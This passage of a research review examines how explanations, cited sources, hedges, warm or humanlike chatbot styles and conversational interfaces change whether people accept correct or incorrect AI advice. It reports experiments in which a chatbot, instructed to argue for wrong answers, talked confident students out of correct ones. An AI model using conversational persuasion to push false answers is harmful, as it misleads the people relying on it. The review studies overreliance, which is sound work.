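| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | +3.0 points |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the questions were misleading. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. The increase for right answers could have been due to chance, but sources clearly had different effects on right and wrong answers (p = .002).

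Kim and colleagues did not ask people for their own answer before showing them Theta's, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from the experiment. The last column of the table serves a similar purpose, because it rises only when people follow right answers more often than wrong ones. It was highest with sources alone.

People still accepted 68.2% of the wrong answers when they were given sources without an explanation. Adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of the sources. This may be partly because people clicked on sources slightly less often when they also had an explanation (22.1% against 27.9% for wrong answers), although that difference could be due to chance.

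Which combination is best depends on how often the system is right. If a is its accuracy and the effects stay fixed, adding an explanation to the sources pays off when

6.5a > 8.7(1 − a), so a > 8.7 ÷ 15.2 ≈ 57%

Kim and colleagues point out that real systems are right much more often than Theta. With such a system, people who saw both explanations and sources would give more correct answers overall than people who saw only sources, but they would catch fewer of the system's errors. Explanations created the same conflict in the medical experiments.

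Readers can sometimes spot a mistake from the explanation alone. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people, but gave the populations of Brazil and the continent as about 213 million and 430 million. People got 30.3% of the questions right when the wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may also have been easier. But readers could check these explanations without opening a source, and the cost-benefit account predicts that explanations will help in that situation.

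### Who clicks, and what clicking does

Most people in Kim's experiment (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that had them. Across all the answers with sources, people clicked 26% of the time.

| | Clicked | Did not click | No sources shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when Theta was right | 81.7% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| Right when Theta was wrong | 37.0% | 24.2% | 19.5% |

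When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source did much better than people who had no sources, but 63% of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer. They either missed the evidence available to them or did not let it change their minds. People who clicked spent 2.1 minutes on a question, about twice as long as those who did not.

When a wrong answer came with sources, people clicked on a source a quarter of the time, and those cases account for a little over half of the gain in accuracy from showing sources. The rest came from cases where people did not click but were still right more often, 24.2% of the time compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. That difference could be due to chance. People also chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway.

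The same problem affects the link between checking and distrust. Ding and colleagues found that people who hovered over a citation rated the answer as less trustworthy. They expected this from the philosopher Annette Baier's theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic alone with the car. On this view, doubt leads people to check. But their abstract describes a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which a reader could easily take to mean that checking caused the distrust.

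Their data fit either order, because people rated each answer only once and nobody recorded what they thought before they moved the mouse. A third factor could also have produced the pattern, such as a difficult question that made people both doubtful and curious. Hovering over a citation number is also a rough measure of checking, because it revealed only a web address and some people may have done it by accident. In the group with five numbers, 58% hovered over at least one, compared with 25% in the group with one number.

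Kim's results suggest that reading a source lowers people's opinion of a bad answer. Participants who clicked on an answer's sources gave Theta lower ratings for how well it justified the answer than those who didn't. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.25 points when Theta was right (5.04 against 5.29) and 0.79 points when it was wrong (4.08 against 4.87). If the larger gap for wrong answers came entirely from doubts people had before clicking, they should have clicked on those answers' sources more often. They clicked about equally often for right and wrong answers, so some of the difference probably came from what they read.

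The 0.25-point difference for right answers is easier to explain by doubt, because accurate sources should have confirmed those answers, and people who clicked still rated them slightly lower. Doubt probably leads some people to check, and checking then gives them more reason to doubt when the answer is wrong. To measure the two effects separately, a researcher would have to ask participants for a rating before they could open a source, have a random half open it, and then ask everyone again.

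### Why a citation can raise trust and reduce overreliance

Random links seem to make people more trusting, but real ones made people better at rejecting wrong answers. The findings differ partly because Ding and colleagues measured an attitude, while Kim and colleagues also measured what people did. When Theta was wrong, sources raised the rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 and people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43, so a questionnaire alone would have made the sources look harmful. But people followed those wrong answers less often when sources were included.

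The links also differed in how much they could help someone who opened them. Kim's sources usually contained the information needed to correct Theta, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it. A random link contains no such information. It can only reassure people who don't open it, and those who do learn that the citation is bad but not whether the claim is false. Kim and colleagues expect that useless or broken links would not help people and might make wrong answers look more trustworthy.

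The tasks gave people different reasons to check the sources. Kim's participants had to answer a question that few of them could have answered alone, while Ding's only had to rate answers to questions they had chosen. They may have chosen some of those questions because they already knew the answer.

In ordinary use, most links seem to lead to real, relevant pages, as Kim's did, but most people leave them closed, as Ding's participants did. If the drone software linked every verdict to the right log entries, an operator who opened the links would catch some of its mistakes. The links could not help her tell right verdicts from wrong ones if she left them closed, because they would look the same beside both.

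## How conversational style affects trust

The drone operator has to stop and open the log entries to check a verdict against them. In a chat, she can ask the software why it labelled a burst as an attack, and the reply might expose a mistake. But she might also find the verdict more believable just because it comes as a helpful reply to her question, even if a dashboard would have given her the same facts.

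### Why the same facts may seem more credible in a chat

People may apply social rules to machines. Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s, and Nass and Moon reviewed it in *Machines and mindlessness* (2000). They argue that people can treat a computer like a person without believing it is one, because cues such as turn-taking trigger social responses without much thought. One rule of human conversation is that speakers try to tell the truth, and someone who applies this rule to a chatbot will tend to believe its answers. Researchers could test this by showing people the same text and changing only whether it seems to come from a conversational partner.

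Fluency could raise trust even if people don't respond to the system as if it were a person. People find a text more credible when it is easy to read, even if only because the print is large or the words are simple. As with explanations, they may also take smooth writing as a sign of competence. Researchers could test the effect of fluency by keeping the speaker and the facts the same while making the text clumsier or harder to read.

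Users may also feel that a reply answers them personally when it fits their question. A reply can name the operator's drone and the time of the burst, which a general article on network attacks would not do. To isolate this feeling, researchers could show each exchange to a second person who had not asked the question and so would read the same words without getting an answer to a question of their own.

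People notice how well a chatbot follows them. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, then asked what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 24% mentioned whether it understood their perspective, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. These answers are about how human the chatbot seemed, not how much people trusted it. In an interview with Penn State, the researcher Sundar said that people like being able to have a human conversation with ChatGPT and trust it more as a result.

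### The same text from a chatbot and an encyclopedia

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants rated the credibility of short answers to general-knowledge questions. Some read the answers as encyclopedia entries, some watched a video of a chatbot typing them, and others heard them from a voice assistant. Half of the answers contained errors, such as advice to make loud noises on meeting a wolf so that it would not notice you.

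In both experiments, people were worse at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard them from the voice assistant than when they read them in the encyclopedia. The evidence on the chatbot is weaker. People did worse with it than with the encyclopedia in the second experiment (p = .029), but the difference in the first could have been due to chance (p = .21). Labeling the sources ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, rather than leaving them unbranded, made no difference.

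When asked about the sources in general, the same people rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy. So they could be wary of chatbots as a source and still believe a particular chatbot answer too readily.

These experiments also help to separate the possible explanations. Participants found the chatbot's text no easier to understand than the encyclopedia's, so ease of reading cannot explain the difference. They were watching somebody else's conversation, so getting answers to their own questions cannot explain it either. But they felt more strongly that they were interacting with an intelligent being (3.53 out of 7 in the second experiment, compared with 2.56 for the encyclopedia). That makes social rules the most likely explanation of the three, although Anderl and colleagues never varied this feeling on its own. The typing video may also have changed how people read the text.

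A later experiment found a clearer effect. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts. The false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each person saw all four texts as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

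| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Readers found false texts more credible when they were presented as a conversation, but the format made no reliable difference to how they rated true texts. The effect was larger in the forum format, where the speakers were people, so it does not depend on a belief that machines are objective. People who often used language models were no less affected.

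However, the formats differed in more than conversation. The article had a photograph, and the forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise. There were also only two false texts, so the result could depend on something peculiar to those claims.

### First-person speech and hedges

A chatbot can write "I found signs of an attack" or "The system found signs of an attack". Reviews disagree about how much this choice affects trust. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites work by Cohn and colleagues as part of its evidence that "I" and emotional language make answers seem more credible and less risky. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes weaker results from Cohn and colleagues. Replacing "the system" with "I" did not make the system seem more humanlike overall, and it had small effects on perceived accuracy and risk, sometimes in opposite directions.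 *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), a collection of ways to make generated text less humanlike, reports only that "I" increased trust "in some contexts".

First-person speech may matter more when it expresses doubt. Before their experiment with Theta, Kim, Liao and colleagues studied hedges, or phrases that signal uncertainty, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They gave 404 American online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the workers also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so the experiment is now mainly useful as evidence about readers, not current chatbots.

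One group saw plain answers from an AI. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
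| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and confidence in it, and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed all three in the same direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects, but when they compared the two kinds directly, only willingness to use the AI differed reliably. The evidence that first-person hedges reduce overreliance more than impersonal ones is therefore weak.

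The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other. The hedges still helped, probably because they led people to search the web themselves. The AI was right only half the time, and people without it, who mostly searched the web, did better than people with it. In the group with first-person hedges, people reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

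Random hedges would be less useful with a better system. Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If a is the AI's accuracy and these effects stay fixed, the hedge helps only when

15.2(1 − a) > 11.7a, so a < 15.2 ÷ 26.9 ≈ 57%

For first-person hedges, the corresponding changes were 8.4 and 3.0 points, which gives a limit of about 74%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but many current systems would exceed both limits.

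The two kinds of hedge may also have worked differently. An impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer it accompanied by 13.8 points, and a first-person hedge lowered it by 6.1. People who saw first-person hedges seem to have become warier of the AI's other answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they answered correctly about 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw only plain answers.

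People's explanations for the hedges fit this pattern. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People in the impersonal group more often attributed them to conflicting information or a hard question. A limitation of the AI is a reason to doubt all its answers, not just its answer to one hard question.

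First-person wording did not make the AI seem more humanlike, so seeming humanlike cannot explain the wording's effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that "I" makes a message more engaging, and warn that it could strengthen unjustified confidence as well as doubt. People in other cultures may also read hedges differently. *Humanizing Machines* reports that Americans take "maybe" as polite, while Koreans take it as evasive.

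### How a hedge differs from an alert

When software hedges a verdict, the hedge can help a drone operator choose what to check, as long as hedged verdicts are wrong more often than unhedged ones. A red banner doesn't help with that choice because it looks the same for weak and strong alerts.

Suppose the software gives 100 verdicts and 80 are right. It hedges on 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones. Of the 28 hedged verdicts, 43% are wrong, compared with 11% of the other 72. The operator could find 12 errors by checking only the hedged verdicts. If the software had hedged on 28 verdicts at random, she could expect to find five or six.

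Unlike a banner that appears with every alert, a random hedge may prompt her to check some verdicts and not others. But the verdicts she checked would be no more likely to be wrong than the ones she skipped. She could also become overconfident about the rest if she took the lack of a hedge as a sign of high confidence.

### Warmth and the decision to check

A friendly tone gives no information about whether an answer is right. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested its effect on 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions. Everyone saw a chatbot's answer to each question, and the chatbot was right half the time. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.

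The researchers had the chatbot rewrite its neutral answers in a warm style to keep the content the same. The warm versions began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, click a web-search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). If someone had an even chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's wrong answer, warmth would raise that chance to about 67%. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but warmth had almost the same effect on agreement with right answers (p = .057). It seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, without changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Even that is uncertain, because the effect on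 agreement across all answers was weaker (p = .077), and warmth did not reliably change accuracy.

Warmth also did not change whether people checked the chatbot's answers, which depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited an ordinary website for all six questions, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sites and more likely to message the chatbot, so they tended to check its answers by asking it again.

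The sample probably left out some of the people who check least. Most people who started the survey dropped out after learning they had to install the extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. The comparison was further limited because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm version.

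Competence seems to matter much more to trust than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show low, medium or high competence and warmth, and had 58 people talk to every combination. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Of the two, only warmth made the chatbot seem more humanlike.

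In another study, 57 people talked to chatbots that showed different kinds of empathy. They trusted a chatbot more when it showed that it understood what they were thinking or feeling, but not when it seemed to share their feelings. This fits the idea that people trust a reply that answers their question. The test is imperfect because a chatbot that understands a question better may also give a better answer.

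### Humanlike agents and trust after mistakes

Designers can also give a system a face, a name or a human manner. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied these features for 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike chatbot had a human emoji and a local name, varied its response times, wrote informally and asked friendly follow-up questions. People rated it as more humanlike than the plainest version, by 0.39 points out of 5, but not as more competent. The most humanlike chatbot did not raise trust in every country, whether the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire or a game played for money.

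Humanlike presentation may affect what people say about a system more than what they do. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students saw the opinions of fictional participants, some in a plain text box and others from an animated character. Students rated the animated character as more trustworthy but conformed most to the opinions in the text box. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* gives a reason to expect this difference. A picture of a humanoid robot may make an adviser seem trustworthy, but it doesn't help the user predict when the advice will be right.

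A human appearance might matter more after a system makes mistakes. In three experiments in *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers held up better, especially when people were more uncertain. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience. Trust differed much less between the advisers when they all tried to repair it as a person might.

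Resilient trust is useful when a good system makes an occasional mistake, because it keeps people from rejecting later advice that is right. But these advisers were becoming less accurate, so calibrated trust should have fallen too. Trust that held up was a step towards overreliance.

Later work casts doubt on the effect. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. In the small brain-imaging study *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, people came to use bad advice less from a human than from a machine, the opposite of what would be expected if trust in humans were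 more resilient.

People may also judge a humanlike system more harshly when it fails. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, argues that a failure feels more like betrayal when the AI seems able to act for itself. *Humanizing Machines* similarly reports that human cues raise expectations, so a single failure can make users angrier. Whether trust survives an error may therefore depend on what people expected and how the error appears, and can't be predicted from humanlike design alone.

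### What users can gain by asking questions

Participants in most of these experiments on conversational style had little or no conversation with the system. Anderl's participants watched other people's exchanges, Kim's read prepared answers, and about 60% of Yazan's never sent the chatbot a message. The best argument for conversation is that users can ask about the point they doubt, which helps only if they do ask.

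Suppose the operator thinks the software is right 80% of the time, so the odds that its verdict is right are 4 to 1. She asks whether the drone was installing an update during the burst, and the software looks this up in the maintenance log. If the log shows an update for 5% of right verdicts and 70% of wrong ones, then

Odds after "yes" = 4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 0.29, or a 22% chance that the verdict is right

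Odds after "no" = 4 × (0.95 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 12.7, or a 93% chance that it is right

Her question helps her tell right verdicts from wrong ones because the reply depends on evidence that the verdict did not use. If the chatbot only defended its verdict, it would be equally convincing whether the verdict was right or wrong, so its reply should leave her estimate at 80%, even if she felt surer.

Conversation can also make missing information easier to notice. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged restaurants from a conversation or from a Yelp-style table. When the restaurant's inspection grade was missing, people were more likely to mention it as a factor in their decision if they had heard a conversation, and more likely still if there was a pause where the grade should have been. The operator might likewise notice that information is missing if a chatbot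 declines to answer her question, but not if it makes up a plausible answer.

Yazan and colleagues found a little evidence that asking helps. People were slightly more likely to be right on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did (p = .037). But people chose when to ask, and they may have asked more about questions they were already working harder on. In the drone experiment, by contrast, the people who could chat were the most likely to give up right answers for wrong advice.

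A fairer test of the two arguments would give everyone the same friendly chatbot but vary how it answers questions. For half of the users, it would look up new evidence before replying, and for the rest it would only restate its reasons. If both groups became equally willing to accept its advice, right or wrong, the conversation would only be making the advice more persuasive. If the users given new evidence kept more of their right answers and corrected more of their wrong ones, the benefit would come from what they learned.

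## Alerts, dashboards and conversation tested against each other

A few experiments have given people the same advice in different forms and counted how often they followed it when it was right and when it was wrong. The closest to the drone operator's situation is Nguyen and colleagues' study of intrusion alerts, but there is good reason to doubt its figures.

The 57 participants, 19 in each group, had some experience of machine learning. One group saw only the software's verdict on each of 20 alerts, six of which it got wrong. The second could open a dashboard that showed how each measurement affected verdicts in general, which measurements mattered most to the current one, what small change would have reversed it, and what verdict an altered burst would get. The third could ask a chatbot for the same information and get answers in ordinary sentences. The researchers included some wrong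 verdicts with high confidence so that participants could not rely on the software's confidence alone.

People with the chat agreed with the software most often and had the lowest RSR, although they reported almost the same trust as people with the dashboard. Accuracy was 0.62 with the verdict alone, 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chat.

### The same figures in two studies

Groups of 19 are small, and Nguyen and colleagues report only whether the three groups differed overall, with no test of the dashboard against the chat. Their test statistics are also too large for so few people. For the test they used (Kruskal–Wallis), the statistic H is roughly

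H ≈ (number of people − 1) × share of the variation that lies between groups

Based on the averages and spreads in the paper, the groups account for about 19% of the variation in RSR, so H should be about 11, but the paper reports 38.26.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on loan decisions with 306 participants in five groups, three of which correspond to the three in the drone study. The same calculation there gives an H of 38.26 for RSR.

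| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, both studies | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switching, both studies | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR, both studies | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR, both studies | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy, loans | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy, drones | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The standard deviations and all five test statistics also match, and only two accuracy figures differ. Two separate experiments on different tasks would not produce this match by chance. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the match or cite the loan study.

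Even for accuracy, where the averages differ, both papers report H = 9.09. That value gives p = .059 with five groups and p = .011 with three, so the drone study's "significant" improvement in accuracy rests on a statistic that was also reported for different data. Until someone explains the overlap, the two papers should count as one result about loans.

### What the loan experiment found

In He and colleagues' study, each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, both before and after seeing an AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot that they controlled with buttons and menus. For one of these two groups, the chatbot also steered participants towards the facts they had relied on in their first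 answer. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot.

The paper does not say how often people followed right and wrong predictions, but the rates can be worked out. Let x be the share of right predictions that people ended up agreeing with, and y the share of wrong ones. Each application had two possible answers, so

Agreement = 0.7x + 0.3y

Accuracy = 0.7x + 0.3(1 − y)

Solving these for each group gives the first two rows below, which rounding could shift by a point or two.

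| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 76% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 70% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Final answers correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average time spent | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

With only the prediction, people agreed with the AI somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong. That gap nearly disappeared with the dashboard, and with the GPT-4 chat people agreed more often when the AI was wrong. Compared with the dashboard, the chat raised agreement by about one point when the AI was right and eight points when it was wrong.

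The statistical tests support part of this pattern. RSR was reliably lower with every kind of explanation than without one, and lower with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard. Only the ordinary scripted chat group had a reliably higher RAIR than the prediction-only group. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone. Steering people back to their own reasons made no reliable difference to trust or reliance.

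People using the GPT-4 chatbot spent nearly twice as long on the study as people with the dashboard, although part of that time went on typing and waiting for replies. Haste therefore does not explain why they accepted the chatbot's answers. They also learned less about the AI. The three facts they named as mattering most to their decisions matched the AI's ranking less well than those named by people with the dashboard or a scripted chat.

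He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understand something better than they do. That fits the GPT-4 group's weaker knowledge, but the researchers did not measure the illusion directly. The chatbot's written summaries may also have drawn attention away from the charts, which rank the facts explicitly.

People with the GPT-4 chat were the most likely to give up a right answer, but trust ratings would not have revealed this. On all three trust scales, they tended to report slightly less trust than people with the dashboard. The groups differed reliably on only one scale, which asked how understandable and predictable the AI was. The paper's abstract says conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the paper's tests found no reliable difference in either.

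Two features of the design weaken the comparison with GPT-4. The researchers added that group as a follow-up, after registering their plans for the other four, so its members may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. Each person's RSR is also very coarse because it is based on only three wrong predictions. Still, the groups had about 61 people each, and the fall from 0.29 to 0.11 is large enough to take seriously.

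The dashboard's effect on wrong predictions may occur because extra detail can look like extra support. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not indicate accuracy. People still followed the verdict more often when they could see that the conclusions agreed, but seeing them conflict did not change their decisions.

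Agreement between two sources is often a good sign outside an experiment, so people were applying a sensible rule, but this experiment was designed so that the rule would not work. Their failure to respond to disagreement is harder to justify, because the same rule should have made them more cautious.

### Chats that help people read data

A chat may do less harm when it is meant to help people understand a system rather than give them a verdict to accept. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals to 42 people who had experience making decisions at work. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made errors a thoughtful person could spot, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

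All participants saw the same charts of how each factor affected the prediction. Half could also ask a chatbot about the charts, while the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups practised on 16 cases, with feedback after each. They then made new predictions without help or feedback, for a bonus that depended on their accuracy.

Both groups were more accurate than the model. The average error was about 121 rentals for the model, 101 for people who had used the chatbot and 98 for people with the fixed page. The two groups also did about equally well on questions about how the model worked (50% and 47% correct) and where it went wrong (34% and 31%). Like the loan experiment, this one did not find that a chat improved accuracy or understanding compared with a static display of similar material.

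The two experiments cannot be compared on overreliance, because Kruschel and colleagues have not reported how often people accepted the model's bad predictions. Their chatbot was also unavailable during the scored predictions, so it could not argue for any of them. The researchers doubt that a larger sample would change the result much, but their data don't rule that out. The three-rental difference has a margin of error of about 13, so the chatbot could have cut the average error by as much as ten rentals or raised it by as much as 15. Many participants also made little use of the help they had.

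*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 134 industrial decision-makers answered questions about factory data using either a chatbot or a dashboard. Chatbot users found the work less demanding. They were also more accurate on the easiest task, scoring 0.93 out of 1 compared with 0.86 for dashboard users. On the hardest task, which required combining many pieces of information, chatbot users scored 0.47 and dashboard users 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

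People can get a single fact faster by asking a chat than by searching a crowded screen, but a dashboard keeps all the facts in view while they compare them. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), five people with healthcare backgrounds who tried both also saw strengths in each. Figliè's experiment did not test reliance on advice, because the dashboard offered none. The two groups gave similar answers when asked how likely they were to act on the information from their interface alone.

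### A conversation against a one-line hint

Jones and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a conversation and a much simpler message. In each of their four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to the same size. Participants then received advice on five of the questions, one at a time, and answered each again. The first four pieces of advice established the adviser's track record, and the researchers used the fifth to test how much that record mattered.

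The third experiment had 420 students. About half discussed each question with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes. The rest saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer and gave no reasons. For the last question, the researchers used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students were 95% sure of these answers on average, and the assistant always supported a wrong answer.

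Students who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one 42% of the time after the conversation and 17% of the time after the hint, giving RSRs of 0.58 and 0.83 respectively. Given how sure the students were, fewer than 3% would be expected to switch by chance.

Low confidence therefore cannot explain the whole effect of conversation, but it probably contributed to the high agreement rates in the first two experiments. In those experiments, the last question was one the student felt unsure about, and students agreed with the assistant about 84% of the time.

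### What a record is worth without feedback

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the final disagreements, they sided 95% of the time with an assistant that had been right four times out of four, 80% with one that had been right twice, and 61% with one that had always been wrong. The second experiment was identical except that nobody told the 128 students which answers were correct. They then sided with the three assistants 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so four wrong answers in a row barely affected how often students sided with the worst assistant.

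The third experiment assigned feedback at random and repeated the test with hints. The table shows how often students gave up their right answer on the last question.

| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

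With feedback, a good record made both kinds of advice more persuasive. Without it, neither difference was reliable.

Whether a good record mattered more for the conversation than for the hint depends on the scale. A good record raised the conversation's success by 46 percentage points and the hint's by 19. It multiplied the odds of success by about 7.6 for the conversation and 5.2 for the hint. Jones and colleagues had chosen the odds scale in advance, and on that scale the difference could easily be due to chance. They conclude that conversation and a good record probably contribute separately. On that view, students learned whether the assistant was a good or bad guide to the answer, as they would with any signal, and did not build a special trust by talking to it. A second measure, the change in students' confidence, gave slight support to the opposite view (p = .049).

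Students with hints also failed to learn without feedback, so the problem was not limited to chat. In the gauge experiment on alarms, by contrast, people who heard a false alarm could look at the gauge and see the mistake. Being able to check the gauge may have taught them to be wary of a bad alarm, and any interface, plain or rich, could lack such a check.

In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), although they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to reject some of the always-wrong assistant's answers but not to conclude that it was a bad adviser. The ratings could also have resulted from the students' behaviour, because those who had rejected an answer had reason to remember it as wrong.

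### Whether conversation helps people recognise the truth

The assistant was wrong on every final question in the third experiment, so the comparison of 42% with 17% could show only the harm from conversation. On the first four questions, the assistant's advice was sometimes right. Among students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant, those who conversed with it came to agree with its right answers 81% of the time and its wrong answers 48% of the time. With hints, the figures were 25% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones. On these questions, conversation therefore looks better than hints on RAIR but worse on RSR.

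| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.81 | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| Hint | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

If people accept advice at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, RAIR and RSR add up to 1. The sum for hints was close to 1, as expected when a message gives no reasons to judge. The sum for conversation was clearly higher. If the assistant were right in half of the disagreements, students would reach the correct answer in about 67% of them after a conversation and 47% after a hint.

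This is the best evidence in these experiments that a richer interface can help people tell good advice from bad. But the assistant was always right on these four questions for one group of students and always wrong for another, so the difference could come from what students had learned about their assistant. On the first question, before either assistant had a record, the conversation's success rate was 65% for true answers and 59% for false ones, which could be chance. However, if students had learned whether to trust their assistant, its record should also have mattered on the last question, and without feedback it did not.

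To avoid this problem, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant disagreed with the person and its record could not explain the result. The assistant won 81% of these when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. Almost all the advantage came from people who had been confident. The researchers estimated that arguing for the truth raised the assistant's win rate by about one percentage point with someone who was 50% sure of their first answer and by 17 points with someone who was 90% sure.

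People who were confident and right could resist a false argument, probably because they knew something that contradicted it. Similarly, medical explanations misled physicians less than the public. In the persuasion experiments, however, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, while those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

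Some of the truth's advantage may have come from the assistant giving up on false answers. It abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. It had particular trouble arguing that a sourdough starter that doubles daily would reach half its ten-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. Students could expose the contradiction by questioning the assistant, which they cannot do with a one-line hint.

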